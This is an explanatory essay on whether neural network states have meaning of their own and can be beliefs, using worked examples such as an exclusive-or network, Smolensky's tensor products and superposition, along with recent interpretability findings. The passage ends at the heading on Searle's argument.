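# Whether neural network states have meaning of their own, and whether they can be beliefs

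## Two ways to describe the state of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a system of simple processing units joined by weighted connections. Each unit takes in numbers, adds them up and sends a number on. The idea began in the 1940s as a model of nerve cells, and today's large language models are networks of this kind. At any moment the state of a network is a set of numbers, which people describe in two ways. A causal-functional description identifies what caused each number and what it affects. A semantic description specifies what the numbers represent, for example that a pattern stands for dogs or for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Since the late 1980s philosophers have argued over how the two descriptions fit together, whether the meaning really belongs to the network, and whether any state of a network could be a belief.

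### A network small enough to work by hand

Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, one at the bottom and one at the top, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. A network of five units can control this lamp. Two input units have the values p (bottom switch) and q (top switch), each 1 when its switch is up and 0 when it is down. Two more units, A and B, each receive both p and q. An output unit receives the values of A and B, and the lamp is on when the output unit's value is 1. A and B are called hidden units because they sit between input and output, and together they form a hidden layer.

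Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. The receiving unit adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (its bias), and applies an activation function to the total. In the staircase network that function is a simple step: the unit takes the value 1 if the total is above zero, and 0 otherwise. These settings work:

- A is 1 if p + q − 0.5 > 0
- B is 1 if p + q − 1.5 > 0
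- the output is 1 if A − B − 0.5 > 0

| Bottom switch (p) | Top switch (q) | A | B | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | off |

An activation pattern is the list of values that a group of units takes on for one input, such as (1, 0) for A and B. It is also a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and researchers usually picture it that way when there are thousands of units.

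The network needs its hidden layer. Suppose the switches fed the output unit directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. The lamp has to be off when both switches are down, so b ≤ 0, and off when both are up, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. But the lamp also has to be on when only one switch is up, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No weights and bias satisfy both. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that networks without hidden units cannot perform certain tasks, and exclusive or is the simplest of these.

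In practice nobody picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights. A program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired output, and shifts each weight a little so as to shrink the difference. For a connection into an output unit, a standard rule sets the change at the learning rate times the error times the sending unit's value. If the lamp should be on but is off, the sending unit is at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.1. Hidden units have no desired value to compare with. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986, gets round this by working out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and correcting the weights into it accordingly. (The method needs a smooth activation function in place of the step.)

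The correction depends only on the final output, so nobody has to decide what the hidden units will represent. More than one arrangement gives the right output. For example, A could come on only when the bottom switch alone is up, and B only when the top switch alone is up, with the lamp on if either unit is on. The two networks light the lamp for the same switch positions, so someone on the stairs could not tell them apart.

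A large language model is a network of this kind with billions of weights, which training adjusts until the network is good at predicting the next piece of a text. The network turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Each layer recomputes that list, partly from the lists for the other pieces, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece.

### One hidden state, described twice

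When the bottom switch is up and the top one is down, the hidden layer of the first network is in the pattern (1, 0). In causal-functional terms, A's total is 0.5, so A takes the value 1, and B's total is −0.5, so B takes the value 0. A then contributes 1 to the output unit and B contributes nothing, which leaves a total of 0.5 and turns the lamp on. We can give this account without mentioning switches, and it would be just as true if the input values came from two thermometers.

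In semantic terms, A being on represents that at least one switch is up, B being off represents that the switches are not both up, and the whole pattern represents that exactly one is up.

In this network the two descriptions match. Each item that has a meaning also has causes and effects as a single unit. For example, A stands for one condition, and it takes one value and sends it down one connection. If we replace A and B in the causal description with what they stand for, it reads as a sensible inference about the lamp.

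The staircase makes a match look easier to come by than it is, because any unit that takes input from only two switches computes a simple function that can always be put into words. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units, rather than a hidden unit of their own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. So the meaning belonged to the pattern over the whole layer, while the arithmetic went on one unit at a time. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992) distinguishes systems in which the objects of computation are also the objects of semantic interpretation from those in which the objects of computation are finer-grained.

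### Content, vehicle and error

A state's content is what the state is about, and its vehicle is the item that carries that content. In the staircase network, the vehicle is a value of A, or a pattern over A and B, and the content is a fact about switches. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that researchers usually tell vehicles apart by their causal effects on later processing. He also distinguishes propositional content, which corresponds to a whole state of affairs (for example, that a cab is approaching), from the smaller contents of concepts such as dog or green.

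Researchers who study the internals of current networks do not always distinguish vehicle from content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes refers to a direction in activation space and sometimes to a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Asking which features a model has may therefore mean asking what it represents or which of its parts do the representing, and answering these questions takes different experiments.

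Anything that has content can misrepresent. Suppose the sensor on the bottom switch sticks at 1. Both switches are down, but the hidden layer goes into the pattern (1, 0) and the lamp comes on. The pattern misrepresents the staircase if it means that exactly one switch is up, but it is accurate if it means only that exactly one input line is at 1. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so we can't tell from the causal-functional description of the units alone whether an error has occurred. According to Martínez, a theory of representation should, among other things, allow for misrepresentation and for content about distant things (the switch) as opposed to near ones (the signal from the switch).

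### Borrowed meaning

One obvious answer to why the pattern is about switches is that the network's designer says it is. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate the common view of such cases with the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", whose ink marks are about Napoleon only because people use them to talk about him. On this view, the same is true of an encyclopedia and of a computer that answers questions from the encyclopedia's text, even if a naive user takes the computer for a person. Such content is called derived, while original content does not come from the content of anything else. Philosophers often draw this distinction in terms of "intentionality", their word for aboutness, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, defines the original kind as intentionality that one cannot explain in terms of other intentional phenomena.

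Daniel Dennett's standard example of derived content, from *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the tester into a certain state, which might be read as "US quarter here now". Some metal slugs put it into the same state, and these cases count as mistakes only because the people who build and own the machine want quarters. If the tester were moved to Panama and a local firm chose it to accept quarter-balboas, which had the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, the same physical state would mean a quarter-balboa. Accepting a US quarter would then be a mistake, even though nothing inside the tester had changed.

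Most philosophers in this debate accept that verdict about coin testers. Dennett goes further by applying the same rules of interpretation to people and denying that anything has original content. His opponents, including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, hold that there is a fact about what a person's thought means even if nobody interprets it.

### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Much of this literature calls original content "intrinsic", which has caused confusion because the word also has a stricter sense, in which an intrinsic property depends on nothing outside the thing that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) gives the example of a penny, whose shape is intrinsic because any exact duplicate must share it. Being in someone's pocket is not intrinsic to the penny, since a duplicate could be somewhere else. Content that is intrinsic in this strict sense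 is called narrow, and any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it. Content that depends partly on the thinker's surroundings is called wide.

The usual test case is a brain in a vat, which a computer supplies with the signals a body would send. Searle, who made the much-disputed argument that running a program can never by itself produce a mind, wrote that as such a brain he could have exactly the mental states he has now, though most of them would be false. On this view, content is narrow. A defender of wide content would doubt that a brain with no past contact with trees could have thoughts about them.

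Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from 1975, is the best-known argument for wide content. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, Oscar on Earth and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth both say "water is wet". Oscar is talking about H₂O and his twin about XYZ, and the usual extension of the argument is that their beliefs differ in the same way, although the two men are the same inside. Gabriel Segal replies that people have reasoned perfectly well with concepts such as phlogiston, which corresponded to nothing in their surroundings, so the environment cannot give every concept of this type its content. Many philosophers accept both wide and narrow content, and some doubt that narrow content exists.

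Whichever side is right, Oscar shows that "not borrowed" and "fixed from the inside" are different properties. If Putnam is right, what Oscar believes depends on the chemistry of the local lakes. Yet nobody had to interpret Oscar for him to believe it. His belief could have content that is original and wide at once. (The reverse cannot happen: if the inside of a system fixes a content alone, no outside interpreter has supplied it.)

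Writers on machines easily shift between the two senses. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on agency and responsibility in language models, defines intrinsic aboutness as independent of outside interpretation and soon afterwards describes it as "internal to the cognitive state". Chalmers made a similar shift in 1992. He observed that the word "dog" on a page borrows its content from the reader, then set aside the suggestion that a token in a computer might get its content from causal contact with real dogs, because such content would depend on the environment. He was answering Searle, whose notion of content is narrow. But for anyone worried only about borrowing, contact with dogs is still a possible source of content. A network whose states get their content from a camera or from its training data would lack narrow content but might still have original content.

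### From content to belief

A belief is more than a state with content. On the standard view, it is a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a whole sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. Different attitudes can be directed at the same proposition. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. Knowing which concepts are active would not be enough to identify the proposition, since the concepts *kill* and *humans* occur both in an instruction to kill humans and in an instruction not to. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which in a network would lie in the activations, from stored ones, which would lie in the weights.

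On most accounts, belief differs from other attitudes in the role it plays. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) describes three parts of that role: evidence typically produces and revises beliefs; a belief disposes its owner to act in ways that would satisfy the owner's desires if the belief were true; and the owner treats the believed proposition as settled when reasoning about other things.

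With these terms in hand, the dispute over neural networks comes apart into three questions, and they are best taken in this order:

1. Do the network's states have content, and if so, is any of it original?
2. Does that content line up with the causal workings, so that the items with meaning are also the items that act as units?
3. Is any such state a belief?

Even if a network's states have content, the two descriptions may not match. For example, we could add a third hidden unit, C, to the staircase network, with both incoming weights at −1 and a bias of 0.5, so that it comes on exactly when both switches are down, and with a weight of zero on its connection to the output unit. According to a theory on which reliable correlation is enough for representation, C represents that both switches are down, even though it has no effect on anything. NETtalk's vowels raise a different doubt, because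 the meaningful pattern does affect the output, but through many separate contributions.

A match is also not enough to make a state a belief. Unit A has a clear meaning, at least one borrowed from its designer. It also acts as a single unit, and something like evidence switches it on. But the staircase network has no desires for A to serve and draws no further conclusions from it, so on the account above A is far from being a belief. Chalmers, by contrast, allows that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal. He counts these as "generalized" propositional attitudes, while granting that the thermostat may have none of the ordinary kind. In a richer system the problem would be to tell the attitudes apart, since a state with the content that the house is on fire might function as a belief or as an intention. Speaks accordingly separates the question of what gives a state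 its content from the question of what makes it a belief, provided that beliefs have something in common that desires lack.

A negative answer to the question about match is harder to interpret. It rules out belief only for someone who holds that each belief must be a separate inner state with its own causal role, a thesis philosophers call propositional modularity. Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast the view that beliefs are representations inside the mind with what they call superficialism, on which having a belief is more like being extraverted. On this view, to have a belief is to be disposed to behave and respond in certain ways, and no single inner item has to be the belief. A superficialist could find nothing inside a network that corresponds to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France and still say that the system believes it.

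## How meaning and computation separate in a distributed network

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky expected most networks that perform difficult tasks to resemble NETtalk, which represented vowels with a pattern across the whole hidden layer rather than with a single hidden unit. In 1988 he worked out what that would mean for theories of the mind.

### Smolensky's levels

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) contrasted his view with the standard model of thought as a program that applies rules to symbols. The symbols in such a program stand for the concepts people use when they talk about the task. A program for circuit problems might have symbols for voltage and resistance and a rule that relates them. Smolensky thought this was a reasonable model of a student who has just read Ohm's law and applies it step by step. Cognitive scientists had mostly assumed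 that an expert applies the same kind of rule unconsciously. Smolensky rejected this for nearly everything people do by skill or intuition, such as seeing, speaking fluently or sensing the answer to a physics problem.

He put three hypotheses in its place:

- The state of the system is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per unit, and an equation containing the connection weights determines how the list changes.
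- The items with the meaning of everyday concepts are patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- A complete, formal and precise description of the system is generally feasible only at the level of the units, which he called the subconceptual level. Descriptions at the conceptual level, in terms of everyday concepts, leave something out or hold only approximately.

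One of his examples was a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained to turn English verbs into their past tense. We would describe the task with words such as "go" and "went". The network's units stood for properties of sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and the network represented "go" as a large pattern over these units.

Smolensky argued that giving each concept its own unit would leave a network too simple for hard tasks. A symbolic program can perform elaborate operations on its symbols, so the symbols can have simple meanings. A unit in a network only adds up its inputs and applies a function to the total. If the units also had simple meanings, with connections for the strength of association between concepts, he thought the network might model how fast people name words but could not answer questions or judge grammar.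 This argument suggests that one-concept units are impractical for hard tasks but does not prove them impossible, since a designer can build a network that runs any ordinary program, with a unit for each concept and many more units for bookkeeping.

The third hypothesis matters most for the match between the two descriptions. Suppose a unit comes on when its total exceeds 1.5, and the patterns for *dog* and *wet* each add 1. Neither pattern turns the unit on alone, but the two together do, so the effect of *dog* depends on what else is active. We can still write down the exact law for two patterns ("on when both are present"), but with thousands of overlapping patterns of varying strength, the only manageable exact statement may be the one about the units. The threshold causes this problem. A purely linear network, in which each unit simply passes on its total, would avoid it but can compute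 very little. In such a network *dog* would always add 1, and Smolensky points out that patterns would obey laws of the same form as units do.

Smolensky and Mary Riley built a model that shows what an approximate law looks like. It answered questions about one simple circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units represented whether the current, each voltage and so on had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Other units each stood for a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The units updated hundreds of times before the network reached an answer, and groups of them settled on parts of the answer in nearly the order in which a rule-based program would have derived them. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answered correctly, as if it contained Ohm's law. When the information was contradictory, it satisfied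 as many of the constraints as it could and broke Ohm's law if it had to. Smolensky compared this to a quantum system that looks Newtonian under the right conditions.

The comparison fits this model, but its designers had built the circuit's physics into the connections by hand, so it is unsurprising that the result approximated Ohm's law. Building more models of this kind could not show whether a network that learns from examples would also approximate rules we can state.

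Smolensky placed his units at a subconceptual level, between the neural and the conceptual, and listed many ways in which real nerve cells differ from them. For example, the position of nerve cells in space matters, and they send discrete signals over long distances. He also made an exception for deliberate rule-following, which he thought could be described reasonably precisely in conceptual terms. A network that could handle language could store a rule as a pattern, retrieve it and act on it. With practice, the weights would come to produce the answer directly, before the network had time to retrieve the rule.

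### Chalmers's definition and the problem of bits

Smolensky's account combines continuous equations, network hardware, and meanings finer than everyday concepts, which need not occur together. Chalmers kept only the relation between computation and meaning. He called the smallest items a computation operates on its computational tokens, and the items that carry meaning its representations. In a symbolic system, every basic representation is also a computational token, and the other representations are built from these, but in a subsymbolic system the tokens are smaller than the representations. At this stage, he used "representation" to mean only something that an observer interprets, so the definition leaves open whether any of the meaning is original.

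This classification does not depend on hardware. The staircase network is symbolic because its units of computation, A and B, are also the things we interpret. Chalmers says the same of any network with one unit per concept. An ordinary computer that simulates a distributed network is running a subsymbolic system.

Chalmers and Smolensky disagree about what single units mean. Chalmers says that they carry no semantic burden, while Smolensky says that they have meanings finer than those of words. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky 1990) describes the output layer of NETtalk, in which each unit stands for a phonetic feature. For the vowel in "we", the units for *front*, *tensed* and *high-frequency* are at 1, and those for *back*, *stop* and *nasal* are at 0. A phonetician can interpret every unit. The computational tokens are therefore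 also representations of phonetic features, but a vowel is represented by a pattern across several units. So calling a network "subsymbolic" is incomplete without specifying which contents are meant. For beliefs, the relevant contents would be those of whole sentences, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

An obvious objection to the definition is that it makes every program subsymbolic, so the distinction is useless. Ordinary programs run on bits, which are smaller than symbols. A program might store the symbol ELEPHANT as eight bits, for example, and do its real computation on those bits.

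Chalmers replies that the program always copies or compares the eight bits as a chunk, so no single bit does anything by itself. The codes are also arbitrary, since we could exchange those for ELEPHANT and APPLE throughout the machine and the program would run as before. In a distributed network, each unit has its own connections and makes its own contribution. If we exchanged the patterns for elephant and dog, the network would stop working properly, and adjusting the weights to fix it would interfere with other patterns that use the same units.

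Computers sometimes operate on individual bits, though. When a chip adds 5 and 6, stored as 0101 and 0110, it works column by column and carries, so each bit has its own effects. We also cannot swap the codes for two numbers without rebuilding the adder. Chalmers can still call the adder symbolic because he counts a system as truly subsymbolic only if we cannot redescribe it as carrying out a symbolic computation at a higher level. We can redescribe the adder as adding whole numbers, and that description is exact within the adder's range.

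This condition matters more than the point about chunks, and it is close to Smolensky's third hypothesis. It also means that nobody can tell from a trained network's wiring diagram whether the network is subsymbolic. A researcher who found an exact higher-level algorithm in a distributed network, with meaningful patterns as its steps, would have shown that the network was symbolic.

### Semantic transparency and a cup of coffee

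In *Microcognition* (1989), the philosopher Andy Clark calls a system semantically transparent if the concepts we use to describe its behaviour map neatly onto the meanings of the items its computation operates on. The circuit program with a symbol for voltage is transparent. NETtalk's output layer is not transparent with respect to vowels, even though a phonetician can interpret each of its units. Clark's term lets us distinguish a unit that has no meaning from one whose meaning falls outside the vocabulary we use to describe what the system does.

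Even if single units don't stand for concepts, we could rewrite the computation in terms of concepts if each one had a fixed pattern of activity that appeared wherever the concept was in use. Smolensky's coffee example is meant to show why this may fail.

The example began with a suggestion from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, in a debate in 1984. To find the network's representation of coffee, take the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky imagined units for rather low-level features:

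| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference represents coffee as found in a cup. Smolensky asks why we should start with a cup rather than a can, a tree or a man with coffee. Starting with the tree would leave us with something like berries on a branch, which are neither hot nor liquid. Each subtraction gives a different pattern, and none is a better candidate than the others for the representation of coffee. One feature, the liquid touching porcelain, doesn't clearly belong to the coffee or to the cup.

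In a symbolic program, the word COFFEE is the same token everywhere, and its context consists of the other symbols around it. In Smolensky's account, context changes the coffee pattern itself. The resulting patterns resemble one another, as members of a family do, without all sharing one feature. The more the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can overlap, the more similarly the network will treat the two.

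Smolensky made up these features, and he called the representation crude. The example shows how a network could lack a fixed pattern for a concept, but not how much the patterns vary in any actual network. If the shared part is large and the rest has little effect, describing the network as having one coffee pattern will be nearly right.

### Who thanked whom

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind needs a language of thought, meaning representations built from parts by something like a grammar. Their main evidence was that thinking is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John thanked Mary can also think that Mary thanked John. We should expect this if both thoughts are inner sentences made of the same parts. In their view, a connectionist network without structured representations leaves systematicity unexplained, while a network that has them, along with processes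 that respond to their structure, is only new hardware for the language of thought.

If we represent a thought by adding up the patterns for the things it is about, "John thanked Mary" and "Mary thanked John" get the same representation, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Smolensky solved this with the tensor product, which multiplies each entry of one vector by each entry of another. He used one vector for each filler (here, a person) and one for each role (the part the person plays), took the tensor product of each filler with its role, and added the results.

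In an example small enough to work by hand, John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). The agent role, for the one who thanks, is (1, 1), and the patient role, for the one who is thanked, is (1, −1). I leave the verb out of the sum to keep it short. Four units hold the products in this order: first filler entry times first role entry, first times second, second times first, and second times second.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
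| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John as agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as patient | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John thanked Mary** (sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary as agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary thanked John** (sum) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns. To find who did the thanking in the first thought, we can multiply its pattern by the agent role. Units 1 and 2 give 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and units 3 and 4 give 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Halving (2, 4) gives (1, 2), which is John. Multiplying by the patient role gives 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2, and halving (6, 2) gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

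This works because the two roles are at right angles, so whoever is in the other role cancels out, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The result has to be halved because each role multiplied by itself gives 2. A finished pattern can also be the filler in a larger one, so one thought can contain another. Smolensky's 1990 paper proves that the parts can be recovered exactly as long as the structure stays within the network's capacity. Beyond that, the answers gradually become less accurate.

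However, no unit represents John alone. The 4 in unit 1 is the sum of a 1 from John and a 3 from Mary, and the other three units are also mixtures. The pair (1, 2) appears nowhere in the pattern.

### Can a part that is not there have effects?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that the first must be present every time the second is. The word "John" is physically present in the sentence "John thanked Mary", but John's vector is not present in the tensor product. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, their real worry was about causation, since no process can respond to constituents that aren't there.

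They also objected that a vector has no unique parts. The four numbers for "John thanked Mary" are also the sum of a filler (4, 3) in the role (1, 0) and a filler (−2, 1) in the role (0, 1), and the numbers alone don't determine which set of parts is the right one. They further objected that the design of a network doesn't guarantee systematicity. Smolensky could wire a network to represent *aRb* exactly when it represents *bRa*, but he could equally wire it to represent *aRb* exactly when it represents *The Last of the Mohicans*.

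Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, has a good answer to the complaint about unique parts. A symbolic machine doesn't divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill" because its builders wired it to treat spaces as boundaries. Similarly, a tensor product network is wired to extract the chosen fillers and roles. In both cases, the right way to divide a representation depends on the machine that uses it. Guarini also argues that a network built on tensor products guarantees systematicity, since the same multiplication and addition work for any filler in any role. That seems right, but the guarantee comes from the decision to use tensor products. A network that learns its own representations would have to learn something similar to have the same advantage.

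Smolensky granted much of the premise about causes. He held that the units, not the constituents, cause the network's behavior, and that the constituents belong to a higher-level description we need to explain it. In a later paper, he wrote that what the computation manipulates has no meaning, and that "the meaningful elements are not objects of computational manipulation".

I think he conceded more than he had to. Another unit could take input from the four in the table, with weights −1, −1, 3 and 3. For "John thanked Mary" its total input is −4 + 2 + 9 + 3 = 10, and for "Mary thanked John" it is −4 − 2 + 9 − 3 = 0. The total stays at 10 whoever John thanks, because the contributions from the patient role cancel out. So an ordinary unit can respond to John being the agent, even though no unit or group of units contains John's vector.

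John-as-agent counts as a cause if it is enough that changing it, while leaving everything else alone, changes the effect. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that it doesn't count if a cause must be a separate item with its own location. We routinely accept causes of the looser kind. For example, the temperature of a room trips a thermostat, though no molecule in the room has a temperature. Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for the stricter requirement, beyond asking in effect how else a process could be sensitive to structure. The cognitive scientist Hadley pointed out that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is correct, it is doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

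They were right, though, that the four numbers by themselves don't make John a part of the pattern and (4, 3) a mere artefact. The weights of the further unit determine this. In a network like this, what counts as a part depends on what later stages of the computation respond to, so a researcher can't identify the parts by looking only at the pattern.

The vectors in the tensor product networks were made by hand, but around the same time Jordan Pollack showed that a network could learn to pack structures by itself. His network took in three patterns, such as A, "and" and B, passed them through a hidden layer a third the size of the input, and learned to reproduce all three. The hidden pattern was then a compressed "A and B", which could be fed back in as part of a larger structure. Chalmers trained a second network to turn the compressed patterns for active sentences into those for passive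 ones without unpacking them first. Aydede cites this as the experiment meant to show that a process can respond to structure that isn't explicitly there, but notes that serious technical difficulties remained.

Even if all of this works, philosophers disagree about whether the result is a language of thought. Guarini argues that it isn't, because a language of thought requires constituents that are actually present. He adds that having a thought might then be a relation to a vector that expresses a proposition, so beliefs would survive. Aydede thinks it is still a language of thought, because all that matters is having structured representations and processes sensitive to that structure, however a machine achieves them. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* likewise argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion survives the alleged counterexamples, even though their argument for it fails. Much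 of this dispute is over the definition of a language of thought. Seven years after the original exchange, McLaughlin (1997) was still answering a reply from Smolensky in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*.

McCoy (2025) proposes that neural networks develop tensor products even when nobody designed them to. The paper compares a symbolic structure to a classical picture, a vector to a Jackson Pollock, and a tensor product to a pointillist painting, in which the dots add up to a scene. In 2019, McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky tested the hypothesis by fitting tensor products to the patterns of trained networks. The fit was close for networks that had learned to store and repeat sequences of digits, but for four models that encoded ordinary English sentences, it was hardly better than the fit of a plain sum of word vectors with no roles. This result is a reason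 not to assume that such structure must be there, but it is little evidence about current language models, because those four models were small by today's standards.

### Features as directions

Researchers now mostly describe the internal states of language models in terms of directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed mixture of units, such as three parts of unit 1 to one part of unit 2. Researchers usually adopt the working hypothesis that a feature of the input, such as being about coffee, corresponds to a direction, and that the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation pattern lies along that direction.

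A common way to find a direction for coffee is to average the activations over many texts about coffee and subtract the average over texts about other things. This is Pylyshyn's subtraction applied to cups, cans and trees together, so features specific to one context tend to average out. The method returns an average direction even if the model makes little use of it, so finding one does not refute Smolensky. But we can use the direction to examine how much of the coffee pattern is common to all contexts.

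In principle, directions have as good a claim as single units to be real causal parts of a network. A unit's weighted total measures how far the incoming pattern extends along the direction given by its weights. The unit with weights −1, −1, 3 and 3 did this for John-as-agent. A later unit can therefore respond to a direction spread over a thousand units as easily as to one unit.

In many current language models, each layer uses weights to read from and write to a list of numbers that passes through the model. We could rotate the whole space, changing every number in the list, and rotate the weights to compensate, and the model's output would be the same. Chalmers argued that we can't exchange two patterns in a distributed network without disturbing the rest. That is still true, but rotating all the patterns together can change the individual numbers without changing anything the model does.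 The hidden units inside a layer can't be rotated this way, because they apply an activation function to one number at a time.

### More features than units

If each feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model could have only as many features as it has units. It can have many more if the directions overlap somewhat, an arrangement called superposition. For example, a network with two units can represent three features by using the directions (2, 0) for *dog*, (−1, 2) for *rain* and (−1, −2) for *Paris*. It represents several features at once by adding their vectors. To test for a feature, it multiplies the resulting pattern by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The feature counts as present if the total is above zero.

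| Features present | Pattern | Test for dog | Test for rain | Test for Paris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (2, 0) | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| rain | (−1, 2) | −2 | 5 | −3 |
| Paris | (−1, −2) | −2 | −3 | 5 |
| dog, rain | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| dog, Paris | (1, −2) | 2 | −5 | 3 |
| rain, Paris | (−2, 0) | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units carry three features, and the tests are right except when all three features are present. The three vectors then cancel, and the pattern is the same as if none were present. An activation function that sets negative totals to zero would give zero for each absent feature. Neither unit has a meaning we could state in a word. The first is positive for a dog and negative for rain or Paris, and the second has different values for rain and Paris.

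Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves. They trained networks to compress features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. When features were often present together, the networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was rare, so that few were active at a time, the networks represented more features than they had units, with some interference between them. Most of the things mentioned in a language model's input are rare in this sense, since a given sentence seldom concerns dogs, rain and Paris all at once.

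Superposition makes Smolensky's third hypothesis concrete. In the table, the test for *dog* gives 4 when the dog is alone and 2 when it is also raining. A law such as "if *dog* is present, the next unit comes on" will hold in most circumstances but fail in crowded ones, and we have to go back to the numbers to say exactly when it fails. Tensor products deteriorate in the same way when a structure exceeds the network's capacity. The quality of the conceptual description therefore depends on how crowded the pattern is, which researchers can measure.

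### Are the directions real parts of the computation?

To find directions nobody thought of in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation pattern as the sum of a few of them. These directions often look meaningful, but it is harder to establish whether the model itself uses them, and results from 2025 are mixed.

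In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a related method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The features affected the answer as their meaning would lead us to expect, even though nobody had designed this large model to have such parts. They are causes in the same looser sense as John-as-agent, because changing them changed the answer.

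The lists are less stable than this success suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random starting point. One set of large autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that some directions break down further. One for Einstein, for example, split into directions for scientist, Germany and famous person.

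This is Fodor and McLaughlin's objection about unique parts, now supported by data. Guarini could answer it for tensor products because the designer had chosen the fillers and roles. Nobody chose them for Llama, so only the way later layers respond could settle whether Einstein counts as one part or three. Some may respond to Einstein in particular and others to anything German, in which case there is no single correct list of parts.

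The parts can also span more than one direction. Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they changed the position on the circle while the models were working, the answers changed accordingly. A single direction through the circle would put some days at one end and some at the other, so it would not capture how the models use the circle to count round from Sunday to Monday.

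## Whether internal structure can give a pattern its meaning

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the points for the weekdays form a circle in the same order as the week. Perhaps the points mean weekdays because of this arrangement, whether or not a researcher ever labels them. A network state could then have content of its own. Searle's best-known argument implies that it could not, because a network only applies formal rules to numbers.

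### Searle's argument

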